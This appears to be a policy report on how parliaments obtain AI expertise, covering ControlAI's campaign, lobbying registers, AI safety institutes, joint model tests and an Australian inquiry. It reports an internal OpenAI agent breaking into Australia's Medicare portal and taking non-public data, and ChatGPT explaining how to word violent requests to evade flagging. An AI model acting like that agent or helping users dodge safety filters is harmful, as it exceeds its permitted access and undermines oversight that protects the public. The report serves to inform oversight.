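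The public campaign began in June 2026. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* says that superintelligent systems could "escape human oversight, and upend international stability", and that Canada should negotiate an international "trust but verify" regime to prohibit their development. Miotti (2026), *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, made the general case the same month, arguing that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity.

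A supporter who writes as abramdemski said 33 politicians backed the statement when the campaign launched. ControlAI's list from early June had only 13 entries. Twelve were individuals: three Liberal MPs, four Conservative MPs, one independent MP and four senators. They included former ministers Steven Guilbeault and Jonathan Wilkinson. The thirteenth was Martin Champoux, who signed for the Bloc Québécois MPs. If the total of 33 counts each Bloc MP, about 21 of the supporters were included through one party's decision. The support still crosses party lines, which is unusual for such a drastic proposal, but the total does not show that 33 politicians each studied the question and reached the same view.

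By November, Buteau reported more than 40 public supporters. That is about three for every ten lawmakers he had briefed, although some of the Bloc's members may have joined without a briefing. ControlAI reports that about half of the politicians it briefs in the United Kingdom go on to support its campaign. But the British statement calls only for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems, not a ban, so one would expect a lower rate in Canada.

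These are the group's own figures. The most detailed outside assessment, lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, is very favourable. It compares the British campaign with eight others and finds that ControlAI recruited parliamentarians unusually fast for its size. However, its authors disclose that they belong to a community that some ControlAI staff founded, and that they let ControlAI comment on the draft before publication.

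Critics who share the worry about AI have argued that signatures and briefings are weak evidence of the British campaign's success, and that it would be a better sign if lawmakers made AI takeover one of their core issues. They also thought that some less dramatic aims, such as better tests of models and more money for the UK's AI Security Institute, might do more good than a campaign for a moratorium. For a parliament, the number of signatures matters less than whether the signatories could explain the proposal. Neither ControlAI nor its critics have published a test of what lawmakers knew before and after a briefing.

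The briefings seem to have affected whom committees heard. Miotti says the group's work led to a series of hearings on AI risk and superintelligence in the Canadian parliament, though this is hard to check because AI was in the news anyway. But the witnesses he lists include himself, Buteau, Connor Leahy, Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, and David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher in Montreal who has also endorsed the Canadian statement. They work for different organisations and may well have reached their views separately, but a member who treated their testimony as independent confirmation would still be overestimating the evidence.

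### Company lobbying in Ottawa

Canada's lobbying register records some of AI developers' contact with parliamentarians. Lobbyists must report each "oral and arranged communication" with a designated public office holder, a group that includes ministers, members, senators and senior officials. Emails and unplanned conversations therefore need no monthly report. Reports are due by the 15th of the following month, according to the Office of the Commissioner of Lobbying of Canada's *Recent Monthly Communication Reports*. A company's reports name its most senior paid officer, whether or not that person took part, so readers cannot tell whether a member met an engineer or a lawyer.

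In August 2026 Lobbied Canada, a website that presents the register's contents, listed 11 communications for Anthropic. The stated subjects were programmes to help Canada's digital economy grow, and AI policy, including intellectual property and online safety. The entry does not give Anthropic's position on these subjects, so a member could not learn from it whether the company supported, opposed or never raised a duty to report incidents.

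Black, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Influence of Big Tech Lobbying on Canadian Tech Policy*, found the same problem in lobbying entries on a bill about online harms. Salesforce grouped trade, procurement, law enforcement and access to information together without saying what it had discussed. LinkedIn's lobbyists gave the details as "online harms, protection of minors and their data online". Most of Google's in-house lobbyists in Canada had previously worked in government there. Members and senior officials may not lobby for five years after leaving office, but staff below that level face looser limits. Canada does not require companies to disclose what they spend on lobbying.

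Black and colleagues want stricter rules, and their claims sometimes go beyond their evidence. For example, they suggest that Salesforce may have chosen vague wording to hide its aims, but a badly designed form could produce the same result. Their description of the entries is more useful to a parliament and is easy to check. Canada's commissioner of lobbying, Nancy Bélanger, also hopes that a review of the Lobbying Act will bring more transparency, according to her office. She is an agent of Parliament and reports directly to parliamentarians, so a committee can ask her which changes would help most.

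Domestic companies have interests too. Cohere has spent about $1 million since 2023 on lobbying in Canada, the United States, Europe and the United Kingdom, according to the Investigative Journalism Foundation, a Canadian news organisation. Over seven months, it received nearly $250 million from the Canadian government and signed agreements to help Canada and the UK use AI across their governments. Its staff are therefore unsuitable as the only advisers on whether the government should buy a language model, however well they understand the technology.

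Lobbying increases when a bill is near. Penrose (2026) reported in *Lobbying heats up in anticipation of Internet safety bill* that dozens of groups, from Google, Meta and TikTok to child protection agencies, were trying in May 2026 to influence a planned online safety law. If a committee waits for the bill before it looks for independent advice, these groups will already have started lobbying.

Ireland's register has a different gap. Each return lists the officials a company lobbied during the period it covers, but not which meetings each official attended. For example, a return in Lobbying.ie's *OpenAI Ireland Ltd. (OpenAI)* lists two virtual meetings, on 13 January and 18 March, but an official named in it may not have attended both.

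Anthropic's 11 communications are far fewer than Buteau's 200 briefings, but the figures count different things and may cover different periods, and developers can also work through trade associations. Still, the contrast fits what lgonza found in the United Kingdom, where AI companies mostly approached ministers and ControlAI mostly approached backbenchers. Between late 2024 and the end of 2025, industry representatives outnumbered others by almost nine to one in AI meetings held by ministers at the British technology department. If Ottawa is similar, the government hears mainly from companies while many members hear mainly from a campaign group. The government and these members may then have quite different ideas of what AI can do when they debate it.

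### Checking advice from people with an interest

Members can start by asking who funds the people and groups that advise them. Black and colleagues cite a civil society report on European Union workshops about the Digital Markets Act, a law on large online platforms, which found that 848 of about 4,000 participants had not disclosed their links to large technology companies. The question also applies to campaign groups. In 2023 the Canadian news site The Logic ran an article on the funding and motives of people who work on AI safety. AIGS Canada, a non-profit that works on AI governance, objected in *AIGS’s rebuttal to The Logic’s article “Doom Inc.”* that the article made people with a sincere concern look malevolent. It also acknowledged that the charity Open Philanthropy had been a big source of money for the field.

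Witnesses can easily disclose their ties to other groups. When Gabriel Alfour of the AI safety company Conjecture gave evidence to a committee of the House of Commons of Canada, he said in his opening remarks that he had also helped found ControlAI. Leahy, then Conjecture's chief executive, appeared beside him. By April 2026 Leahy was ControlAI's United States director and spoke in that role to a committee of the Senate of Canada. A committee that keeps a list of witnesses' past and present posts will notice such connections, which help it judge how many separate opinions it has heard. The connections do not show that a witness is wrong, and a company's engineer or a campaigner may know the subject better than a neutral official.

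The next step is to find an expert who disagrees. The Senate committee heard Leahy together with Emily Laidlaw, who holds a research chair in cybersecurity law. Laidlaw added legal expertise, but a law professor may not be the right person to dispute a forecast about what models will be able to do. On the Commons committee, Bloc member Luc Thériault raised the objection himself, telling Leahy and Alfour that some people would call their case alarmist because superintelligence does not yet exist and may be a long way off (openparliament.ca, *Evidence of meeting #20 for Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics*). It was a good question, but the two witnesses he was challenging were the ones who answered it. A machine-learning researcher who expected slower progress could have told him which of their points were weak.

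Members should also ask for claims that can be checked, and have a researcher check them. For example, ControlAI's Canadian statement refers to a warning by Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads that AI poses an extinction risk "on par with nuclear war". The best-known warning of this kind is a one-sentence statement published in 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit. Its signatories said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other large risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. They were comparing priorities and did not say that the risks were equally large. ControlAI's British statement follows the original more closely. The Canadian wording does not refute the campaign, since the signatories were certainly alarmed, but a research service could have found the difference in an hour and told every member who was thinking of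 signing.

Members can check companies' claims in the same way. If a developer says that a reporting duty would drive investment away, the member can ask which investment, how the company reached the figure and whether it already accepts a similar duty elsewhere. It helps to ask for the answer in writing and for permission to publish it, because others can't correct an argument made only in private. Black and colleagues point out that many public interest groups put their policy papers online, while the register shows little about companies' positions.

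### Capture or silence

The serious objection to relying on such advice is that it can lead to capture, in which lawmakers come to see a subject as the people they are supposed to regulate see it. Black and colleagues think the risk is greater with AI because few people outside the companies understand it, which lets the companies decide how everyone else discusses the problem. They give Canada's AIDA as an example. They say that large technology companies pressed for voluntary and flexible rules, that the government negotiated mainly with industry, and that the bill failed partly because privacy groups and others did not trust the result. The bill also ran out of time, lapsing when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025.

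Campaign groups can capture members in a similar way. A member whose only long conversation about advanced AI was with ControlAI may come to think that superintelligence is the only issue and a ban the only serious response. The group needs support and donations, and it measures its success partly by how many lawmakers sign on to its campaign, though it does not profit from the policy as a company might.

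Campaigners can reply that many members would otherwise hear nothing about these risks. Miotti writes that his group often meets lawmakers who had never heard of the risks of superintelligence. He has a reason to emphasise this, but other evidence supports him. According to lgonza, only one sitting legislator anywhere, the US congressman Ted Lieu, had signed a statement on extinction risk from AI when the British campaign began in December 2024. The joint report that Europe's technology assessment offices published that year did not mention loss of control, so campaigners were raising a subject that parliaments' own advisers had left out.

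The reply justifies listening to interested groups, but not relying on them alone. ControlAI's 200 Canadian briefings, at about half an hour each, took at least 100 hours of lawmakers' time. An analyst at the Library of Parliament could probably write a good neutral paper on the proposed treaty in about the same time, and every member could read it, including those no campaigner or company has tried to meet.

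## Getting information from AI safety institutes

Parliamentary researchers work mostly from public documents, but much of the important information about a new model is not public. An AI safety institute can test the model, and the developer may give it information that it would not give a parliamentary library. Among countries without frontier AI developers, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and India have institutes. How much their parliaments can learn from these institutes depends on what developers share with them and what they are allowed to pass on.

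### From access to a published result

An institute first needs access to a model. It can buy access like any customer or download an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the trained parameters. To test a closed model before release, or with its safeguards removed, it usually needs the developer's consent. The two sides must agree on which version the institute will see, for how long, and what it may publish. Even a strong institute can struggle to reach this point. Eight developers agreed in 2023 to let the UK's institute check their models before launch, but The Logic reported in 2024 that it then had trouble getting access.

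The developer's home government can also delay foreign institutes' access to a model. In late June 2026, OpenAI limited the early release of a new model to the United States, according to AFP's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026). The restriction was brief, as OpenAI planned to release the model to the public on 9 July (AFP's *OpenAI to launch new model after US freeze*, 2026). But institutes abroad would have missed the weeks before public release, when an outside tester's findings can most easily lead a company to change its safeguards.

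In July 2026 the international network of institutes completed its first guidance on testing AI models. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), summarises it. Under this guidance, testers should define what they want to find out, then choose suitable benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks. They then try different prompts, tools and settings to find out the best the model can do, a step known as elicitation. If they do this badly, a dangerous model can look harmless. They should also log each run and check for software faults that could have distorted the results.

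Canada's institute argues that the last step, reporting, should follow "selective disclosure", in which evaluators publish a test's aim and method but withhold details that could help someone misuse a model, such as datasets on chemical weapons or successful jailbreaks. This standard is useful to a parliament because evaluators can keep hazardous details secret but must still disclose that a test took place.

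An institute in a non-host country can carry out all these steps on open-weight models and on models that anyone can pay to use. Some of this work takes little computing time. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) studied 12 African evaluation projects and found two whose African teams controlled both the design of the tests and the resources to run them. One of these, a study of speech recognition by Sunbird AI in Uganda, used only about 20 hours on advanced AI chips. However, none of the 12 projects documented access to a closed model's internal workings or to a closed model before its release, so their evidence came too late to affect the developer's decision to release.

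A country without frontier AI developers may have something to offer companies in return for earlier access to their models. In October 2026, an Australian parliamentary committee recommended requiring companies that want to train models in Australia to give security agencies early access to new models, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). This would work only if companies wanted to train there enough to accept the condition, and a country without cheap power or land for data centres would have less to offer them.

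### Six institutes compared

The table shows when each government founded or announced its institute, where the institute sits, and whether the country ran models in the joint tests that the international network has published. The last column is based on coding by Adan and colleagues.

| Country | Founded or announced | Where it sits | Ran models in joint tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | February 2024 | A government agency for information technology | Yes, at least once |
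| Singapore | May 2024 | A university research centre | Yes, as a lead |
| Canada | November 2024 | The innovation ministry | No documented run |
| South Korea | November 2024 | A state-funded electronics research institute | Yes |
| India | January 2025 | A hub linked to universities and other partners | Not a member of the network |
| Australia | November 2025 | The industry department | Yes, before it had an institute |

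Australia took part in the tests without an institute of its own. It joined through its Department of Industry, Science and Resources, which drew on researchers at Data61, the digital arm of the national science agency, according to the department's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). A government with a good public research laboratory can therefore start testing before it founds an institute.

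South Korea's institute probably has the firmest legal footing, because the country's AI law provides for one. The others rest mainly on decisions by ministers, who could redirect or close them in the same way. But no institute in the table, including South Korea's, is known to have a general legal power to make a foreign developer hand over an unreleased model for testing.

Budgets are hard to compare because several institutes belong to larger bodies and governments announce funding for different periods. Australia announced A$29.9 million for its institute in late 2025. South Korea planned for about 30 staff when its institute opened.

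Canada's figures are the clearest, but they don't show whether the institute's funding has increased. The institute began with C$50 million over five years, an average of C$10 million a year, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025), a briefing that officials wrote for the minister's use in Parliament. In June 2026 the national AI strategy also included C$50 million for the institute, according to McLauchlan's *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy* (2026). The government has promised C$100 million in total if this was new money, but only C$50 million if it was the same money. A member could find out by asking at a budget hearing.

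According to the same briefing, the money pays for a small office in the ministry that handles policy and international work. It also funds academics through the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a research charity, which announced ten short projects in June 2025 and two longer ones that November. The National Research Council runs projects for the government and had started 13, on subjects such as detecting deepfakes, making robots safe and the risks of autonomous agents. Much of this research is useful, but the money does not pay for a large laboratory testing the newest American models.

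Canada therefore relies heavily on partners for testing. In October 2026 it renewed an agreement with the United Kingdom to exchange information on frontier AI regularly and to explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). It had signed a memorandum with South Korea's institute that July and an earlier one with Cohere. The Cohere agreement may give Canada's institute practice working with a Canadian developer, but the institute can learn little from it about the risks of the strongest models.

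Members may learn which AI models their government can access by questioning ministers, as happened in Canada with Anthropic's Mythos model. When Anthropic first let selected organisations test Mythos, under a programme called Glasswing, The Logic reported that no Canadian department or company was on the list. A Canadian senator then asked the AI minister, Evan Solomon, whether he had talked to Anthropic about including Canada. Solomon said he had discussed it with the company's senior leaders that morning. The government later gained access, according to a brief summary by the news digest AI Today, but the safety institute may not have. A department could use the model to look for flaws in its own software without ever testing whether the model is dangerous.

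### The international network and a joint test

Governments set up the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in 2024. It has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The UK coordinates it. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* describes this as a change of mandate as well as name. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is part of the standards agency NIST, hosted the San Diego meeting and intends to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions (NIST, 2026).

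The network has published three joint tests. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes the third, from July 2025, which examined AI agents in two parts. Singapore led the first part, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Its dataset covered nine languages and had about 1,500 tasks and 1,200 tools for the agents to use. Two models acted as agents, two others judged whether the agents had behaved safely, and people who knew the languages checked the judgments.

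The agents' best pass rate in any language was about 57% with one model and 35% with the other, whereas an earlier joint test of ordinary conversation had produced rates of up to about 99%. The two tests used different tasks and models, so the gap does not show exactly how much riskier agents are. The agents did only slightly better in English overall, and in some cases they did worse in English than in other languages. The models used as judges disagreed with the human checkers 23% and 28% of the time, and were too lenient in most languages.

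The UK led the second part, on hacking. Testers from the UK, Australia and the EU AI Office gave two open-weight models tasks from two public benchmarks, with ten attempts at each task. They then varied the settings and found that doubling the amount of text a model could process in each attempt produced almost no extra successes. They also found that software faults in the test environment had affected between 13% and 40% of the tasks the models failed. The models could still have solved these tasks another way, but the faults may have made the models look less capable than they were.

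If a minister reports that a model passed a safety test, a member of parliament can ask whether a person or another model judged the answers. If a minister reports that a model failed hacking tasks, the member can ask whether anyone checked that the tasks worked.

The results themselves are less useful to parliaments. The testers mainly wanted to improve their methods, and they identify the models only as Model A to Model F, so a member of parliament cannot tell whether a ministry at home uses one of them. The results are also old. Adan and colleagues, writing in November 2026, found no joint test published after July 2025, and AI agents have become far more capable since then.

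The division of work also matters to a country that joins. Adan and colleagues recorded what each member did in the three exercises. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Australia ran tests in both of the later exercises, and France, South Korea and the EU AI Office did so in the third. Canada and Kenya are the only members not recorded as running tests in any exercise. Canada translated material, checked answers, wrote the analyses for Cantonese and Farsi, and helped analyse the hacking results. Kenya did similar work in Kiswahili, and in the third exercise it also wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, which the lead institute then ran.

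Since Canada is rich and Kenya is not, lack of money cannot be the whole explanation. Canada may have chosen to contribute languages, but the documents don't show whether it did. Either way, a country that has only translated and checked answers has not shown that it could repeat the test without the lead institute's help.

India's absence had a more direct effect. Automated judging was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and the first two are major Indian languages. No Indian institute took part, and the Canadian government's briefing lists Telugu among Canada's contributions. An Indian MP who wants to know whether AI agents are safe for Telugu speakers would have to rely partly on work done in Canada.

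### The EU AI Office

Most institutes have to ask developers to cooperate. The EU AI Office can require it, because it does most of the European Commission's supervision of general-purpose models on behalf of 27 countries. It can demand documents and information from a developer. If these are not enough, or if it suspects a serious risk, it can evaluate the model itself, through an online interface or by examining the source code, and appoint outside experts to help. It can then require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model. Developers of models with "systemic risk", the most capable class, also have to report serious incidents to the Office.

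These powers are much stronger than those of the six national institutes, but they do not guarantee the skill to use them well. The Office was one of the three members that ran the hacking tests in 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). Adan and colleagues class it as having run tests that others designed. Running them is useful experience, but enforcing the Act takes more skill, because the Office may have to design a test for a new model and defend the result against the developer's lawyers.

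The powers also do not cover a model that a company has not offered in Europe, and the Commission could not use them to overrule the American restrictions on Mythos.

A national parliament in the EU has no direct right to the Office's findings, but it can still learn a fair amount. The Act requires the Commission to publish an up-to-date list of the models it classes as having systemic risk, so a committee can check whether a model its government uses is on it. A committee can ask its minister what the country's representative heard at the European AI Board. It can also invite an official from the Office to a hearing, or send the Commission a written opinion, which the Commission normally answers within three months.

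Members may overlook their national regulator as another source of information. If a regulator cannot finish investigating a high-risk AI system because it lacks information about the underlying model, it can ask the AI Office to obtain that information. Members can ask how often their regulator has done this and how long the AI Office took to respond. The answers would show whether the European arrangement works for their country, without revealing any company's secrets.

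Confidentiality limits all these routes. The Act protects trade secrets and other confidential information that the Commission and national authorities obtain, so a minister may know an evaluation's findings but be unable to publish them. The EU's powers therefore do more to help governments get information from developers than to help parliaments get it from governments.

### How findings reach members

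Parliaments most often get information from an institute through the minister's answers. For a question about why the government created the institute, the Canadian briefing suggests the minister say that AI brings benefits and risks, that the government created the institute to study the risks, and that the institute works with Canadian researchers and foreign partners. This answer contains no findings, though the question did not ask for any. The background notes are much more detailed, and Canada publishes these briefings online, so a member who reads one first can ask about a particular project, which is harder to answer with general points.

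Solomon gave a similar answer outside Parliament. Asked at a conference in September 2026 whether he believed AI posed an existential risk, he replied that the government took all the risks seriously and pointed to the institute and its C$50 million in government funding, according to The Canadian Press's *Why are we talking about an existential threat from AI?* (2026). He did not say whether the institute had found anything relevant to the question.

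Members can also learn about an institute's work from annual reports. CIFAR publishes a yearly review of the research it manages for the Canadian institute, and its *A year of impact for AI safety in Canada* (2026) links to the review for 2025. The review is a research funder's account of its own projects, so it probably doesn't cover everything the institute learns from developers or allied governments.

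Members in all six countries could use some form of budget scrutiny, though they may have to question the parent ministry instead of the institute. Australia's is particularly useful because Senate committees question officials directly at estimates hearings several times a year. South Korea's National Assembly inspects ministries and public bodies every autumn. In India, a standing committee examines the spending requests of the ministry responsible for information technology, and Canadian committees can do the same with the innovation ministry. Members in Singapore and Japan can question ministers when parliament considers the budget. A good budget question has a countable answer, such as how many models the institute tested in the past year, how many it tested before release, and how often a developer refused.

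Confidential briefings can reveal more, but few members get them. Under their October 2026 agreement, the UK and Canada will use "appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting". Five Eyes is their intelligence partnership with Australia, New Zealand and the United States, and ordinary Canadian committees have no access to its channels. Canada's National Security and Intelligence Committee of Parliamentarians, whose members hold security clearances, could examine how the government handles findings about dangerous models. But it reports to the prime minister, who can have sensitive passages removed before Parliament sees the report.

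Parliaments have made little use of secondments, and none of the six countries appears to have a regular scheme for lending institute staff to parliament. In a few months, a tester could teach a committee's analysts how to read an evaluation without revealing any secrets. The UK and Canada are already exploring staff exchanges, and either country's parliament could ask to take part.

A statutory duty to report to parliament would be the most reliable route, because a minister could not drop it when the findings were embarrassing. None of the six institutes appears to have such a duty for its test results, but a short clause in an AI law could create one. The clause might require the institute to list each year the models it tested, the kind of access it had to each, its main findings, any requests that developers refused, and its reasons for withholding anything. This would be consistent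 with the Canadian institute's own argument for selective disclosure.

On 9 November 2026 the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed a declaration with companies including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The signatories agreed to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). The first list of signatories did not include Google or Meta. The passage on publication doesn't set a deadline or say who decides what is sensitive, so members in these countries who cite the commitment could start by asking the minister about both.

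### Whether an institute gives parliament expertise

A minister may argue that parliament does not need technical advisers because the country already has an AI safety institute. Events in Canada after the shooting at Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, are a good test of this argument.

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge. OpenAI had earlier banned the attacker from ChatGPT for worrying conversations but had not told the police, and the attacker had opened a second account. Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, summoned the company and then asked the safety institute to examine its safety procedures. On 10 April he announced that the institute had access to all of OpenAI's "protocols" and was writing a report, according to Narcity's *AI safety institute looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026). On 30 April he said that the institute was still working out exactly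 what it would get from OpenAI, and that the talks covered sensitive information about algorithms (Narcity, *Ottawa to wait for OpenAI info on Tumbler Ridge*).

A member who relied on the first statement would have believed for almost three weeks that the institute had all the material. The institute was negotiating for it, and Parliament heard about the negotiation from the minister, who had a political interest in showing progress. He also argued that the government had to see what OpenAI provided before it could regulate, so any delay by the company could also delay the law.

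The public learned more from the American magazine *Mother Jones*, which in September published the first description of what was in the attacker's two accounts. The magazine reported that ChatGPT had explained how to phrase violent requests so that OpenAI's systems would not flag them again (described in Vennavally-Rao, 2026, *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI*). The institute may have known some of this already, and police work and the families' privacy can be good reasons to keep such material confidential. But a committee considering rules for chatbots in the spring could have used what the institute knew only if somebody had told the committee.

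An institute therefore gives expertise to the government first, and to parliament only if the government or the law allows it. This does not justify building a separate laboratory for parliament. Canada spends about C$10 million a year on an institute that has no documented model runs in the joint tests, while TAB, the German parliament's technology assessment office, covers every field of technology for about €2.6 million. A second laboratory would compete with the first for the same few specialists. It would also need its own agreements with developers, and a company that hesitates to show an unreleased model to one public body is unlikely to show it to another.

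A much cheaper option is for parliament to employ one or two people who can read an evaluation and notice what is missing from it. Parliament can also influence what the institute studies. France's institute advises evaluators with limited resources to begin by asking which decision their work will inform, for whom, and which results would change it. Most institutes will probably think first of a minister's decision. A committee that expects to vote on an international convention could ask the institute a year ahead to test something relevant to that vote.

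A committee can also find out how independent the institute is. Adan and colleagues judge this by whether an evaluator can choose what to test, run the test, publish the result and continue when new models appear, all without approval from whoever supplies the model or the computers. Every year, the committee could ask the head of the institute whether it meets these four conditions for each model. The institute may meet all four for an open-weight model, but it may have to admit that it relies on another country's results for the newest American model.

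## Holding an inquiry and questioning foreign developers

Findings from an AI safety institute usually reach parliament through a minister, but a select committee can get evidence directly from a developer by holding an inquiry. The house sets the subject and deadline. The committee collects written submissions, questions witnesses in public and reports its findings, and the government then replies. Australia's parliament held an inquiry into AI between August and November 2026, and OpenAI sent its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, from the United States to answer questions about an agent that had broken into a government website.

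### The Medicare breach

The website was a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The most detailed account is Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister later gave to parliament.

On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of the company's public models was researching medical spending. It tried to get non-public data from a national health institute and failed, then broke into the Medicare portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI's security staff had recorded the incident by 12 August, during a review of billions of past training and evaluation runs. On 10 September they emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. They wrote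 that the model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions without an account or password, and that they had found no evidence of access to patient records.

Services Australia's staff noticed the email about 36 hours after it arrived and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear about it until nine days after the email. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told the public later that month.

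When Parliament set up its AI committee on 20 August, OpenAI had held a record of the breach for at least eight days, but nobody in the Australian government knew about the breach. It therefore did not prompt the inquiry, although it dominated the first hearing.

### The mandate

The inquiry began as an opposition proposal. In *Joint Statement*, Hastie, Duniam and Violi (2026) welcomed the government's support and named national security, productivity, competitiveness and living standards as the inquiry's main subjects. Both houses then created a joint select committee. Jo Briskey, of the governing Labor Party, chaired it, and the Liberal senator Jonno Duniam was her deputy.

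The terms of reference set out what a house wants a committee to examine. Australia's committee had 14, according to a petition on the campaign site GetUp. *From patchwork to playbook* (Webb, Newcomb and colleagues, 2026) reports that they ranged from the adequacy of existing law to data sovereignty and the use of Australian books and news to train models. Terms this wide let the committee take up a breach that nobody in parliament had foreseen, but they also meant it had to divide its time between developers' safety practices and copyright, jobs and electricity.

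Other parliaments have given the work to existing committees. The Canadian Senate used its human rights committee for a study of AI. An existing committee already has a clerk, analysts and a meeting room, so it can start sooner, but its members will naturally view AI in terms of their usual subject. Australia's Senate also sent a narrower subject to its environment and communications committee in May 2026. Parliament of Australia's *Artificial intelligence and data centres* (2026) lists only two specific terms of reference, on the regulation of data centres and on the effects of AI and data centres on communities, industries and the environment.

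Webb and colleagues also mention a New South Wales inquiry into data centres and a royal commission on AI in South Australia. With so many inquiries running at once, a company can reasonably complain about answering the same questions several times, and it can also choose the friendliest inquiry. The committees could reduce both problems by sharing transcripts and agreeing on who will ask about what.

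A parliament that mainly wants to learn about foreign developers could write much narrower terms of reference. For example, the inquiry could ask what a developer must tell the government after an incident, how quickly, and what happens if the developer doesn't. A final term covering "related matters" would let the inquiry pursue issues that parliament had not foreseen.

### The timetable

The joint committee had to work much faster than the Senate committee that examined AI two years earlier. The Australian Government's response (2026) gives the main dates of the earlier inquiry, and the International Publishers Association's *Australian Senate committee recommends action on AI* gives the deadline for submissions.

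| | Senate inquiry | Joint inquiry |
|---|---|---|
| Set up | 26 March 2024 | 20 August 2026 |
| Time for submissions | 45 days | 25 days |
| Final report | November 2024, after eight months | November 2026, after three months |
| Recommendations | 13 | More than 40 |
| Government response | 1 April 2026 | Still to come when the report appeared |

The person who started the GetUp petition complained that the public had 16 working days to address all 14 terms of reference. They also thought it very likely that the two major parties had already decided the findings, and pointed out that the committee had only one independent member, Kate Chaney. The complaint about time is fair, because a large company has staff to produce a submission in three weeks, while a university researcher or a small charity may not hear about the inquiry until half the time has gone.

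The suspicion that the parties agreed on the findings in advance is harder to support, because some of the committee's main security recommendations responded to the Medicare breach, which neither party knew about in August. The parties may still have agreed in advance on other subjects, such as data centres.

There was also a good reason to hurry. According to Webb and colleagues, the government expected to bring AI legislation to parliament early in 2027, and a report published after the bill would have had less influence on it.

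The early deadline had another drawback. Submissions closed on 14 September, before the public learned of the breach, so anyone who met the deadline wrote without knowing about the incident that would take up much of the first hearing. A committee in this position can invite short supplementary submissions about the incident, and two weeks would probably be enough.

The Irish parliament's Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence chose to report in stages. It published a first interim report with 85 recommendations on 16 December 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Parliamentary Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence published first interim report*. Interim reports suit a subject that changes within months, because a committee can publish what it knows and correct it later. But a government that receives 85 recommendations, with more to follow, can easily adopt only the convenient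 ones.

### Preparing for the first hearing

The Australian committee had 47 days between its creation and its first hearing with developers, on 6 October. A committee can usually find a specialist adviser within a few weeks, so it had time to appoint one, but only if it began searching almost at once. The adviser's most important job before a hearing is to draft questions. For each question, members need to know what a good answer would contain and what to ask if the witness avoids the question.

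Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales, wrote in *The Guardian* on 7 October that it was "disappointing that the committee didn't lob a few harder questions" at Kwon. When Walsh appeared before the committee on 21 October, two weeks after Kwon's hearing, Duniam demanded to know why Walsh had not sent it the tough questions he thought it should have asked (Brookes, 2026, *Toby Walsh bruises some egos at AI committee hearing*).

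Duniam's retort has some force, since any academic can write to a committee, but finding good questions is the committee's job. This committee called the companies 15 days before it called Walsh. If it had heard him first, he could have told members in public what to ask, and Kwon would have had to respond. A UK House of Commons committee took evidence from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees on 13 October and put it to the companies the same day, according to UK Parliament's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

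If the companies can come only on an early date, the committee can still prepare by writing to half a dozen researchers a week before the hearing and asking each for three questions and the answers they would expect. Members without a technical background would then notice when a witness gave a different answer.

### Why a summons rarely binds a witness abroad

Committees normally invite witnesses, and most people accept. Many committees can also issue a summons, an order to attend or to hand over documents. If someone in Australia ignores a summons, the committee can report the refusal to its house, which can treat it as a contempt. Under the Parliamentary Privileges Act 1987, the house can then imprison a person for up to six months or fine them up to A$5,000, and can fine a company up to A$25,000.

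The A$25,000 fine would hardly worry a frontier developer. OpenAI was spending more than US$500,000 (A$717,000) a day to review possible incidents involving its agents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). The fine equals about 50 minutes of that spending.

The greater problem is that a parliament's officers cannot arrest anyone in California, and a Californian court has no duty to enforce an order from the Australian Parliament. Courts can obtain evidence abroad through treaties such as the Hague Evidence Convention, but that convention covers civil and commercial court cases, not parliamentary inquiries.

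A committee can summon the developer's local subsidiary, which is subject to national law. This will produce a witness, but the witness may not have the information the committee needs. For example, a sales director in Sydney may truthfully say they have never seen the incident logs in San Francisco.

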